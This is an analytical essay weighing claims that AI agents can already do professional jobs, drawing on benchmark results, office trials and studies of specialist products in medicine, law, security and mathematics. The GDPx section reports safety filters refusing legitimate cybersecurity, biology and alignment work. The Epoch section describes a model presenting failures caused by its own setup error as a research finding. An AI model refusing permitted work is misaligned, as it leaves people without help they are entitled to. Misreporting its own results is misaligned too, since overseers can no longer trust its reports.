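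A long time horizon on one kind of task does not show that a system is general. AlphaFold predicts in minutes the shape of a protein that a laboratory might need months to work out by experiment. Its time horizon on that kind of task would be very long, yet nobody calls it AGI. A system could in principle complete programming tasks that would take a person a century of work and still be unable to plan a holiday.

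Language models are clearly not like that, and METR's results are some evidence of it. A software task of several hours involves reading instructions, forming a theory about a fault, finding that it is wrong and trying another. Those habits are useful outside software. In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but the horizons differed greatly, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If a model can do 12-hour tasks in software, its horizon in a field two orders of magnitude behind would be about seven minutes. At Sequoia's rate of growth, that horizon would take almost four years to reach 12 hours.

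In some fields, the time a person needs for a task may not be a useful measure. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's own tests on understanding video, where human time was a poor predictor of whether an AI would succeed. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same weakness across a wide range of jobs. A chart of horizons for such work would show a number for each model, but an employer couldn't use it to decide which tasks to delegate.

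The fast growth may also be partly specific to software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, so laboratories can use reinforcement learning on a huge scale. Progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose results are harder to check.

In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that people who share the chart often imply, or state outright, that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR itself rejects that reading. Its human times come from people who are new to the problem, so an eight-hour horizon is closer to a day's work by a freelancer than by an employee who has known the company for years. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. In METR's tests, agents did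 worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Even in software, according to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' code that passed the tests.

Sequoia never claimed that an eight-hour horizon would automate a job, but it used METR's curve to tell founders that agents will do "a day's worth of work very soon". Its own example was a search for someone to hire, which can't be scored automatically. A better test of whether agents are general would measure how quickly their horizons grow in the fields where those horizons are shortest. METR has started to do this. Its November update included tasks that require judgment, and Newsroom America reports that models remained weaker at these than at coding.

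## Trials on real work judged by people

A program can mark an agent's work only if someone has first written a test for a correct result, which is hard for much paid work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives the example of software documentation. A program can confirm that the documentation exists but can't easily measure whether it would help anyone. Since developers train agents heavily on tasks that programs can mark, METR warned that automatic scores might overstate how useful agents are in practice.

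"Figuring things out" mostly refers to work in which someone makes an incomplete request, the worker finds out what it means and what is already known, and a person then accepts the result or sends it back. Trials with human judges come closer to this than METR's chart does, though some include more of it than others. In the largest, agents get a complete brief and people judge only the finished product. In a smaller one, by the research group Epoch AI, agents also have to look for context, as a new employee would.

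### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, built their test mostly from jobs that clients had already paid freelancers to do. They advertised on Upwork, an online market for freelance work, and bought samples of past projects for an average of $41 each. The 358 freelancers they recruited had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the site. The researchers kept 240 of 550 projects, in fields such as architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

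Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job, and the product a freelancer delivered. An agent gets the brief and the files. Three evaluators compare its product with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The agent's "automation rate" is the share of its projects that are accepted. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, so they asked for one overall judgment.

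The table combines their results with those in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* for the autumn 2026 models. The last column is calculated from the percentages, each of which is consistent with a whole number out of 240.

| Agent or model | Results from | Automation rate | Accepted projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 0.8% | 2 |
| ChatGPT agent | October 2025 | 1.3% | 3 |
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% | 4 |
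| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 2.1% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | October 2025 | 2.1% | 5 |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Even the six successes in October 2025 were mostly small jobs. The freelancers had charged $1,720 for all six, or about $290 each, compared with an average of about $630 across the whole set. Agents did best at sound effects, logos, short reports and charts that they could produce by writing code.

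In about 400 evaluations, the judges found poor quality in 46% of the products, missing parts in 36%, unusable files in 18% and inconsistencies in 15%, with some products in more than one group. Failures included a video that ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes, and a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents that couldn't check their own work and fix it, especially when checking meant looking or listening. Those agents were failing to iterate, which is the ability that Sequoia thinks completed AGI a month or more later.

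In January, The Washington Post (2026) quoted Jason Hausenloy, one of the index's researchers, as saying that current models were "not close" to automating real jobs. The index's latest published results were from October 2025 and didn't cover Claude Opus 4.5, the model that had impressed Sequoia. But agents would have had to improve enormously in three months for "hire an agent" to be good general advice by January.

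By November the models had improved enormously. Fable 5.2's score is more than double that of the previous version, Fable 5.1. With 240 projects, the margin of error on Fable 5.2's score is about six percentage points either way, so its lead over the other models is not due to chance, but the one-project gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra could easily be. Developers can't easily have trained on the answers, since the researchers keep 230 of the projects private and none of the descriptions turn up in web searches.

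Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. But two evaluators who each accepted 3% of the products at random would agree about 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the evaluators could recognise borderline work. Borderline work matters much more now that the acceptance rate has reached 41%. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the products became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and allowing more time than the 11 minutes an evaluation took on average.

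People would not score 100% on this measure either. The standard for each project is the work of one freelancer, usually a specialist in that field who was paid for the job. If a second freelancer worked from the same brief, the judges would surely prefer the first one's version some of the time. The fair comparison for Fable 5.2's 41% is that second freelancer's acceptance rate, which might be 90% or 60%.

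The index covers a wide range of work, but Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's place in search results. Sequoia's recruiting example would probably be excluded because its results take time to appear. They also left out back-end programming, which produces the parts of a website or app that users don't see, because judges couldn't easily assess it in a web browser. Coding agents are best at this sort of work, so the index probably understates what a software company would have got from an agent in either year.

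### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI's trial grew out of a smaller one. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho proposed testing AI on tasks that people regularly do at work and repeating the tests as AI improves. He then tried to get the best agents of the day to do his own job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that they failed every task, although Ho expected this to change by the end of the decade. Ho tested only his own job and judged the results himself. But he ran the trial in February 2026, so it is one of the few that used agents from about the time of Sequoia's essay.

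Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the larger trial that followed in October. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its staff's work on graphics, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centres and research design. Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

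Epoch graded the results against rubrics that listed what it would look for in an employee's work. A model's score is the share of items it met, and 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

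In one task, Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch's style, which it had to work out from many examples without any explanation. Its chart contained so much information that it communicated little, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. The differences were scored with a rubric, and a cluttered chart can presumably earn points for accurate data even though an editor would reject it.

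A second failure is more worrying. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. It had completed a long task, from planning the experiment to writing up the results, but it didn't check whether its own mistake had caused a surprising result, as research students are taught to do early in their training.

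A score of 65% doesn't mean that models were 65% of the way to doing the work, as Hong and colleagues point out, because the points may come from the easier items. Simple arithmetic shows how far off a finished task can be. Suppose that a task has ten items and a model meets each one independently with probability q. It completes the whole task with probability q¹⁰:

- at q = 0.65, about 1% of the time
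- at q = 0.90, about 35% of the time
- at q = 0.95, about 60% of the time

Real items aren't independent, but a model can probably still improve for a long time without completing anything to standard, and then begin to complete many tasks within a short period. The Remote Labor Index, which counts only whole projects, may have shown the second stage of this pattern in 2026.

Models with similar rubric scores can also differ widely in quality. On AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work in Anthropic's table, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon all met between 61% and 62% of the rubric. But their Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons, ranged from 1611 for Gemini to 1800 for Opus. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Opus would beat Gemini in about three comparisons out of four.

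*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two new models and four others on Epoch's tasks, and none met the employee standard. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates the retest to 17 November. Anthropic reported 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index the same month.

One feature of Epoch's trial makes AI look less capable than it is. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing it was sensible for a test meant to track progress, but if the researchers remove every task that a model masters, only tasks that models can't do will remain. "No model met the standard" will then stay true long after AI does much of the office's work. Anyone following these results over the next few years should therefore count the removed tasks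 too.

### METR's tests of judgment

The tests that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November had the narrower purpose of finding out how much AI can contribute to AI research. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

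The first result counts more heavily against the model if there were many designs. If a model produces ten and none is useful, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, by the usual 95% standard. With a hundred designs and no success, the limit is 3%. The judges may also have been strict, because METR's staff design evaluations for a living and might reject most of what a competent outsider proposed. A useful comparison would mix in designs by human researchers without telling the staff who wrote which.

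Scoring philosophical arguments isolates a kind of judgment that coding tests miss. No program can check whether an argument works by running it. A good judge has to notice when an argument relies too heavily on one premise, or when a clever reply misses the point, and the only available standard is the opinion of people who are good at this. AI researchers need similar judgment to choose between research directions, because the evidence that would settle the choice arrives months later, if at all.

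METR's result also fits with Epoch's. Astra's pilot experiment, a small evaluation of AI models, failed because Astra misunderstood what it had measured. The two organisations used different tasks and different judges, but found models weak at much the same thing: deciding what to measure and what a measurement means. Both organisations evaluate AI, however, so neither result shows whether models have equally poor judgment in, say, marketing or property law. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticises AI benchmarks, welcomed METR's move to more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results, but said much more work was needed.

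### Difficulty by design

GDPx, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, shows how strongly the choice of tasks affects a score. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes its 206 tasks, which SemiAnalysis made with 14 specialised partners. They cover 11 fields where the firm thinks the best models will be most valuable, including chip design, law, finance and biology. The firm left out industries such as government and real estate because it thinks much of the work there can't justify the price of a top model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%.

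SemiAnalysis wanted a test that left even the best current model plenty of room to improve, so those scores don't mean that the models would fail at four-fifths of ordinary office work. The scores also include tasks that a model didn't attempt. Safety filters sometimes block work in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, and Kan and colleagues think one can fairly argue for or against counting this as failure. Counting it seems unfair when judging a claim about intelligence but right when judging a claim about hiring, because a security firm whose agent refuses the work still has to find someone to do it.

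### A freelancer or an employee

The Remote Labor Index and the trial in Epoch's office set different standards, which is why Fable 5.2's results on them seem to conflict. A freelancer's client provides a complete brief and wants one acceptable product. Epoch wants work that reliably matches its own style and standards, which the worker has to pick up by looking around. A model whose work clients would accept 41% of the time would fail any reasonable test of reliability, even on the same tasks.

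The tasks also seem to differ in difficulty, at least for the newest model. If Fable 5.1 had the same 17.9% chance on each of Epoch's 11 tasks as on a freelance project, it would fail all of them about 11% of the time, so its October results at Epoch needn't mean that the tasks were harder. With a 41.3% chance on each task, Fable 5.2 would fail all 11 only about 0.3% of the time. If it did fail them all in November, Epoch's tasks must be much harder for it than the average freelance project. The missing instructions are a likely reason.

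Sequoia's test, whether you can hire an agent, doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of hiring. For one-off jobs, an agent doesn't have to succeed most of the time to be worth using. Say that a freelancer charges h for a job, an agent costs a to run, and checking its product costs k. A client who tries the agent first, and pays the freelancer only if the product is unacceptable, spends on average

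a + k + (1 − p)h

where p is the agent's chance of success. This is less than h whenever a + k is less than p × h. For a $200 job, a client with Manus in October 2025 could have spent at most $5 on running and checking the agent before it became a waste of money. With Fable 5.2, the limit is about $83. That pays for a fair amount of computing and a careful look at the result, so by late 2026 trying an agent first made sense for many freelance jobs, provided that the client could wait and could tell good work from bad.

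An employer gets less out of the same success rate. Employers hire people partly so they can stop thinking about a piece of work, and they can't do that if everything an agent produces needs checking. Hong and colleagues say that the models' output can be helpful but that a person still has to evaluate it and fix each mistake. Sequoia pictures workers who each manage a team of agents all day, and those workers would spend much of the day on this checking and fixing. That can be productive, but the worker is still doing part of the job, often the part that requires the most experience.

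The work that most needs checking is also the hardest to check. Anyone can see that a video is eight seconds long, but to catch the mistake in Astra's experiment, a manager would have to ask why 22% of the runs had come back empty. A manager who had hired the agent because they lacked research experience themselves might well have published the finding.

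## The products said to do professional jobs already

Grady and Huang base their claim about hiring on start-ups' products as well as general agents. They name start-ups, several of which Sequoia has invested in, and write that each one's product "functions as" a particular professional. They introduce the list with the words "More examples are on the way", so it is a little unclear whether the products are supposed to do these jobs already or only soon, though the present tense of "functions as" suggests already. Eight of the nine entries name a company that sells to one line of work, and the ninth puts general models in the role of AI researcher.

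"Functions as" could mean that a customer who buys the product no longer needs the professional. It could also mean only that the product does something the professional used to do, as a pocket calculator does arithmetic that accountants once did by hand. Which meaning fits depends on how much of the job the product covers and who is responsible for the result.

### OpenEvidence as a specialist doctor

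Doctors type clinical questions into OpenEvidence and get answers that cite the medical literature. Sequoia names one feature, Deep Consult, which writes an in-depth report on a topic. According to *OpenEvidence*, a review of the platform, its maker added the feature in mid-2025 and claims that it mimics research by someone with a PhD.

A study published in JAMA in October 2026 counted 271 million questions that more than 950,000 American clinicians asked the product over two and a half years. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a summary on a site for Swiss doctors, reports that 33.1% of the questions were about treatment and only 13.9% about diagnosis. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of the questions were outside the doctor's own field.

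That last figure is probably the best argument for Sequoia's wording, because a doctor with a question outside her field might once have phoned a specialist. But advising colleagues is a small part of a specialist's job, which is mostly examining and treating patients. The JAMA study didn't measure whether the answers were right, and three of its authors work for OpenEvidence.

Two other studies from 2026 compared OpenEvidence with general models and reached opposite results. One, by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that in this study GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed OpenEvidence on two standard benchmarks and on 100 real questions from physicians. Three doctors from a panel of 12 rated each answer to the physicians' questions without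 knowing which system had written it. OpenEvidence called for a retraction, objecting that the general models had trained on the benchmarks' answers and that the researchers had earlier asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Oermann stands by the results and says the team disclosed its relevant interests.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the reverse. They used 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence in a single week in June. For each question, a doctor in the relevant specialty saw two unlabelled answers and chose the better one, or called them equal. In all, 149 doctors made 1,156 comparisons. Each system's main score was its win difference:

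(wins − losses) / comparisons

On accuracy, OpenEvidence had a win difference of +24.7%, compared with −1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1% for GPT-5.5. In direct comparisons with GPT-5.5, the doctors preferred OpenEvidence 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 15% of the time, and considered the two equally accurate the rest of the time.

OpenEvidence ran this survey and paid the doctors, though outside statisticians planned the analysis and did it blind. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it emailed completed the survey. About half of those who took part already had an OpenEvidence account, and the product's lead was smaller among those who didn't. The doctors also didn't agree very closely. Two who judged the same pair gave ratings within one step of each other on a five-point scale about three-quarters of the time, compared with 52% if they had chosen at random.

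The sources of the questions may help explain why the two results differ. Feng and colleagues took their questions from OpenEvidence, and they note that the NYU researchers took theirs from an organisation's ChatGPT system. So each kind of product won on questions from its own users, who had presumably learned what to ask it. *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* reports a separate blinded test, in which doctors at several centres rated ChatGPT-5 Thinking above both OpenEvidence and a medical system with European certification. The researchers concluded that the results didn't justify relying on any of these systems alone.

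A preferred answer can still be wrong, so a win difference doesn't show how often OpenEvidence would mislead a doctor. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, report error rates for one task, triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. They wrote 30 clinical scenarios with and without objective data such as test results, and varied details such as the patient's background, to produce 960 prompts. They compared OpenEvidence with ChatGPT Health, a product for the general public that had already been given the same test.

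| Result on clear cases | OpenEvidence | ChatGPT Health |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies judged less urgent than they were | 12.5% | 51.6% |
| Patients who could stay at home sent for care | 68.0% | 64.8% |

Overall, OpenEvidence chose the right level of urgency in 71.3% of the clear cases for which it gave a recommendation. It missed no emergencies when it was given objective data, but missed a quarter of them when it wasn't. This is reassuring for a tool used by doctors, who can collect data such as blood pressure, but it also shows how much the product relies on someone else to examine the patient. Jia and colleagues did not test doctors on the same cases, so their figures can't show whether a specialist would have done better.

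The strongest comparisons with doctors involve other systems. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) summarises a study in *Science* which found that OpenAI's o1 consistently outperformed physicians on difficult diagnostic reasoning, including real cases from an emergency department. o1 is the general-purpose model from 2024 that Sequoia credits with bringing reasoning to AI. In October, Microsoft announced that its diagnostic tool, which simulates a panel of clinical experts, was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). Microsoft was describing its own product, and general physicians would normally refer such cases to a specialist.

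OpenEvidence describes its role more modestly than Sequoia does. Darwin, one of the models it launched later in 2026, correctly answered all 660 questions on a medical licensing benchmark. Claude Fable 5, a general model, made two mistakes and scored 99.7%. But OpenEvidence warned that such tests leave out the doctor, and said that physicians use products like its own to support their decisions, not to replace them, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*.

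Some of its users agree. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician who prefers OpenEvidence's answers to those of general models, told Spichak that it would be "crazy" to follow every recommendation for every patient. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, uses it for simple look-ups such as drug doses and takes tricky cases to a general model. This is roughly the opposite of how doctors use human specialists. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 studies, similarly found that the product did best on structured questions that guidelines cover and less consistently on complex cases. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who studies medical AI at MIT, told Spichak that there is too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' health.

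### Harvey as a law associate

Harvey sells an AI assistant and agents for the work of law firm associates, the junior lawyers who do much of the reading, research and drafting for the partners.

The most useful independent test of Harvey dates from February 2025. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, gave Harvey and three competitors seven kinds of task from large American law firms, including summarising documents, marking up contracts and putting events in order. The test also had a control group of lawyers, which LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) describes as a first for an independent test of legal AI. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that an automated system compared the answers with reference answers, without any information about who had produced them.

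Harvey scored 94.8% on questions about documents and 80.2% on chronologies. Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025* notes that the lawyers also scored 80.2% on chronologies, but only 71.1% on extracting data from documents. Harvey and the lawyers both fell about a fifth short of the model chronology, so on this evidence a partner would have had to check Harvey's work about as carefully as an associate's.

In each of these separate exercises, someone had already chosen the documents and framed the question. An associate also has to notice a clause nobody asked about, or call the client when the facts don't make sense. Vals ran the test almost a year before Sequoia's essay, so it can't have covered the long-horizon agents that impressed Grady and Huang, and it may understate what Harvey could do by January 2026.

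In October 2025, Vals compared three other legal products and ChatGPT with lawyers on legal research. Both the specialised and the general AI were at least as accurate as the lawyers, according to Legaltech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). A legal product may still offer a firm advantages over ChatGPT, such as convenience and confidentiality, that an accuracy test doesn't cover.

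Harvey has since published its own benchmark for agents, which presumably tests something closer to whole assignments. Blockchain News' *Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark Results* reports that the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, cost about $50.90 and took 22 minutes per task, and that the faster Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded on only 0.8% of tasks. Associates at big American firms bill several hundred dollars an hour, so $51 would be cheap for work that a partner could use, though the article describes Opus as far too expensive and slow for large volumes of work. The success rate matters more, and a rate under 1% for a capable model suggests that completing a legal assignment is much harder than answering questions about a document.

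American federal courts require a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign every filing, and whoever signs is responsible for the contents. This rule alone doesn't separate Harvey from an associate, whose research also goes through a more senior lawyer. Unlike Harvey, though, an associate can eventually become the lawyer who signs.

### XBOW as a penetration tester

A penetration tester attacks a client's computer systems with permission and reports the weaknesses. XBOW automates much of the search. The company first tried its system on existing hacking exercises, then on new ones it created so that no language model could have seen the answers. It then entered the system on HackerOne, a platform where organisations invite outsiders to find holes in their software. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes how the system became the first autonomous tester to lead the platform's American ranking.

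The AI pen tester reported 285 vulnerabilities, according to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. This is better evidence than a benchmark score because the vulnerabilities were in other organisations' live systems. But HackerOne's ranking depends on volume as well as skill, so a program that can probe hundreds of sites at once may overtake a person who spends a month on one deep flaw, even if that flaw is worth more to the client.

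Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work on XBOW, credits the results to the way the company checks them. He doesn't trust a language model's report of a vulnerability, so a conventional program has to confirm it. For example, if the model reports that an attacker could run a script on a web page, an automated browser can load the page and check whether the script runs. The model can then guess freely, because the checker rejects wrong guesses. This works well where a conventional program can verify success, but it helps little with questions such as whether a company's approval process makes fraud easy.

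The company's founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop in *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting* that staff still guide the system at the start and validate its findings at the end. HackerOne requires this validation for reports from AI. Staff also went through the programmes' rules by hand to establish what the system was allowed to attack. In August, five months before Sequoia's essay, XBOW (2025) wrote that the product "isn't here to replace pentesters or researchers". It said the product frees them to work on flaws specific to one application, which it counts among those "that matter most".

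### Traversal, Day AI and Juicebox

Sequoia offers no test result, customer or case for any of these three products, so its essay gives a reader only the investors' word.

Traversal looks for the causes of faults in companies' software, and Sequoia compares it to a site reliability engineer, the person who keeps a large online service running. Diagnosis is a substantial part of that job, and feedback on it is quick because the engineer can see whether the fault goes away. The engineer also decides whether a repair is safe to make while thousands of people are using the system, and designs the service so that the fault doesn't recur.

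Day AI keeps track of a company's dealings with its customers. Sequoia writes that Day AI fills the roles of the person who finds new prospects, the engineer who explains the company's product to them, and the manager who runs the sales operation. These roles are very different, but they all involve record-keeping, and a product could be excellent at that without being able to do any of the jobs.

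Juicebox searches for job candidates. Sequoia's story of the 31-minute search describes this kind of work, but it doesn't mention Juicebox and ends before the interview, reference check and salary negotiation.

### Aristotle and the year in mathematics

Harmonic's Aristotle proves theorems. It plans in ordinary mathematical language but has to deliver its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. A language model can write a proof that looks right but has a gap in its reasoning, and Lean rejects such proofs.

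However, Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the intended problem. On 30 November 2025, Nguyễn (2025) reported in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion among Lean users, that Aristotle had proved a problem by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős "all by itself". Within the hour, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that before "everyone goes crazy" someone who knew the problem should confirm the formal statement, which seemed to have an issue. Leaving out a condition such as "n is greater than 1" can make a hard problem trivial, and Lean will accept the trivial proof. At least one part of a mathematician's job, checking the formal statement, therefore still required a human expert.

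Erdős posed thousands of problems, which vary widely in importance. In January 2026, AI solved number 728, which is about when products of factorials divide one another. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) calls it the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by AI on its own. Kevin Barreto operated the system, which combined Aristotle with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, and Sothanaphan translated the Lean proof into ordinary mathematics so that more people could read it. This is very good evidence for Sequoia's entry and its timing, and also evidence that Aristotle, the specialised product, had help from a general one.

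Testing models on open problems guards against memorisation, because there is no proof to memorise, but it doesn't guarantee that a solution is original. *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark on Epoch AI's site, asks models for Lean proofs or disproofs of open conjectures. It cautions that a solution may combine existing ideas without adding a significant new one. Many of Erdős's problems had also attracted little effort.

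That excuse does not apply to the unit distance problem. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. Quanta Magazine called it the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model, and considered it innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

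The counterexample is strong evidence of depth. It disproved a conjecture of Erdős's that had been open for 80 years, an achievement well beyond the olympiad medals and doctoral problems that Chen and colleagues counted as expert performance.

The geometry counterexample is weaker as evidence of breadth. Mathematics is unusual because a computer program such as Lean can check every step of an argument, so a system can try an enormous number of ideas and keep the ones that work. Hospitals and law firms have no equivalent check. Language models also write software and mark up contracts, but the evidence for that range comes from tests of those tasks, and the geometry result adds nothing to it.

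Even in mathematics, proving a stated conjecture is only part of the job. Erdős thought of the question that a model later answered, and other people then extended the answer.

### Ricursive as a team of chip designers

Ricursive Intelligence is said to do the biggest of these jobs but has the least public evidence of doing it. Its founders, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, earlier built AlphaChip at Google. Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* credits AlphaChip with cutting floor planning from months to hours and with a part in four generations of Google's AI chips. Floor planning, in which designers decide where each block of circuitry goes, is one stage of a chip design process that typically takes years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

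Ricursive Intelligence started in 2025. In January 2026, when Sequoia wrote that Ricursive's agents "function as chip designers", the company had fewer than ten employees and a valuation of $4 billion, according to Peddie's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*. It later released Ripple-65B Preview, a general-purpose variant of the language model that powers its design platform. The company's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* reports that the model scored 80.5 on TerminalBench 2.1, a coding test, the best result for an American model with downloadable weights. But the announcement doesn't mention any chip designed with the platform, so nobody outside the company can judge how much of a designer's work its agents do.

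### From specialised products to general intelligence

Even if every entry on Sequoia's list were accurate, the eight separate products would amount to a general intelligence only if most of them relied on much the same model for their reasoning. Sequoia's claim therefore depends on the general models.

General-purpose models can do professional work to a fair extent. Harvey's own benchmark ranks models from Anthropic and Google. ChatGPT did at least as well as lawyers at legal research, o1 reasoned better than physicians, and GPT-5.2 Pro was half of the system that solved problem 728. These results are better evidence of generality than the list of products, because they span three professions and nobody built the models for any one of them. They also make the list somewhat redundant, since readers who accept the results don't need it and it isn't strong enough evidence to persuade those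 who reject them.

The products do show how much adaptation a general model still needs. Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's lead to "substantial engineering and customization" for a specific group of users. If AGI is the ability to figure things out, a general model should be able to work out what doctors want from an answer. Needing some training doesn't disqualify a model, since people often need years of it to enter a new profession. But a new doctor does most of the learning herself, whereas engineers at these companies do it for the model. Feng and colleagues gave the general models little prompting, so they may have underestimated how much of the gap a page of good instructions would close.

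A fairer test of Sequoia's idea would give one general agent all eight roles, with the documents and accounts a new recruit would get, and count how many it could do after a month. Epoch AI ran a small version of this test in a single office. The choice of roles would favor the agent, because investors picked these eight as promising from hundreds of occupations, and all except the doctor's are done mainly on a computer.

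The table lists what people still do in each role. Where no source describes this, the entry is an inference from what the job involves.

| Role and product | Best evidence | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist doctor: OpenEvidence | Mixed results against general models; 12.5% of emergencies underestimated in a written test (Jia and colleagues) | Examine patients, decide and treat |
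| Law associate: Harvey | Level with lawyers on chronologies in early 2025 (Intellek) | Choose the task, check the work, sign it |
| Penetration tester: XBOW | 285 reported vulnerabilities and first place in HackerOne's US ranking (NYU Tandon) | Set the limits of the attack, confirm the findings |
| Site reliability engineer: Traversal | None in Sequoia's essay | Approve risky repairs, redesign the service (inference) |
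| Sales staff: Day AI | None in Sequoia's essay | Win the customer's trust, agree terms (inference) |
| Recruiter: Juicebox | None in Sequoia's essay | Interview, negotiate and hire (inference) |
| Mathematician: Aristotle | Erdős problem 728, jointly with GPT-5.2 Pro (Sothanaphan) | Choose the problem, confirm its formal statement, explain the proof |
| Chip designer: Ricursive | The founders' earlier work on floor planning at Google (Sequoia Capital) | Probably most of the design process (inference) |

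## What company records and employment figures show

One of the nine entries on Sequoia Capital's list cites models from OpenAI and Anthropic instead of a start-up's product. In it, Grady and Huang write that GPT-5.2 and Claude function as an AI researcher. Both companies also employ many human AI researchers, and during 2026 they published figures on how their staff use agents. These figures are also relevant to Sequoia's prediction that workers would keep several agents running all day and go from doing the work to managing it.

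Unlike tests, company records cover tasks that come up in real work and weren't chosen because a program could grade them. People who find an agent useless can also stop using it. But the companies sell the agents and decide what to publish.

### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI has published two reports on this, both titled *Research acceleration* (2026). The first, subtitled "The view inside OpenAI", came out on 6 September. The second, subtitled "The jagged frontier", followed on 18 November.

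When Sequoia's essay appeared at the start of the year, the median researcher at OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.2, used coding agents "only in modest amounts". By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a daily median of $2,400 for October, and $23,000 for researchers at the 90th percentile. The agents may not have done four times as much work in October as in August, since switching to more expensive models also raises these figures.

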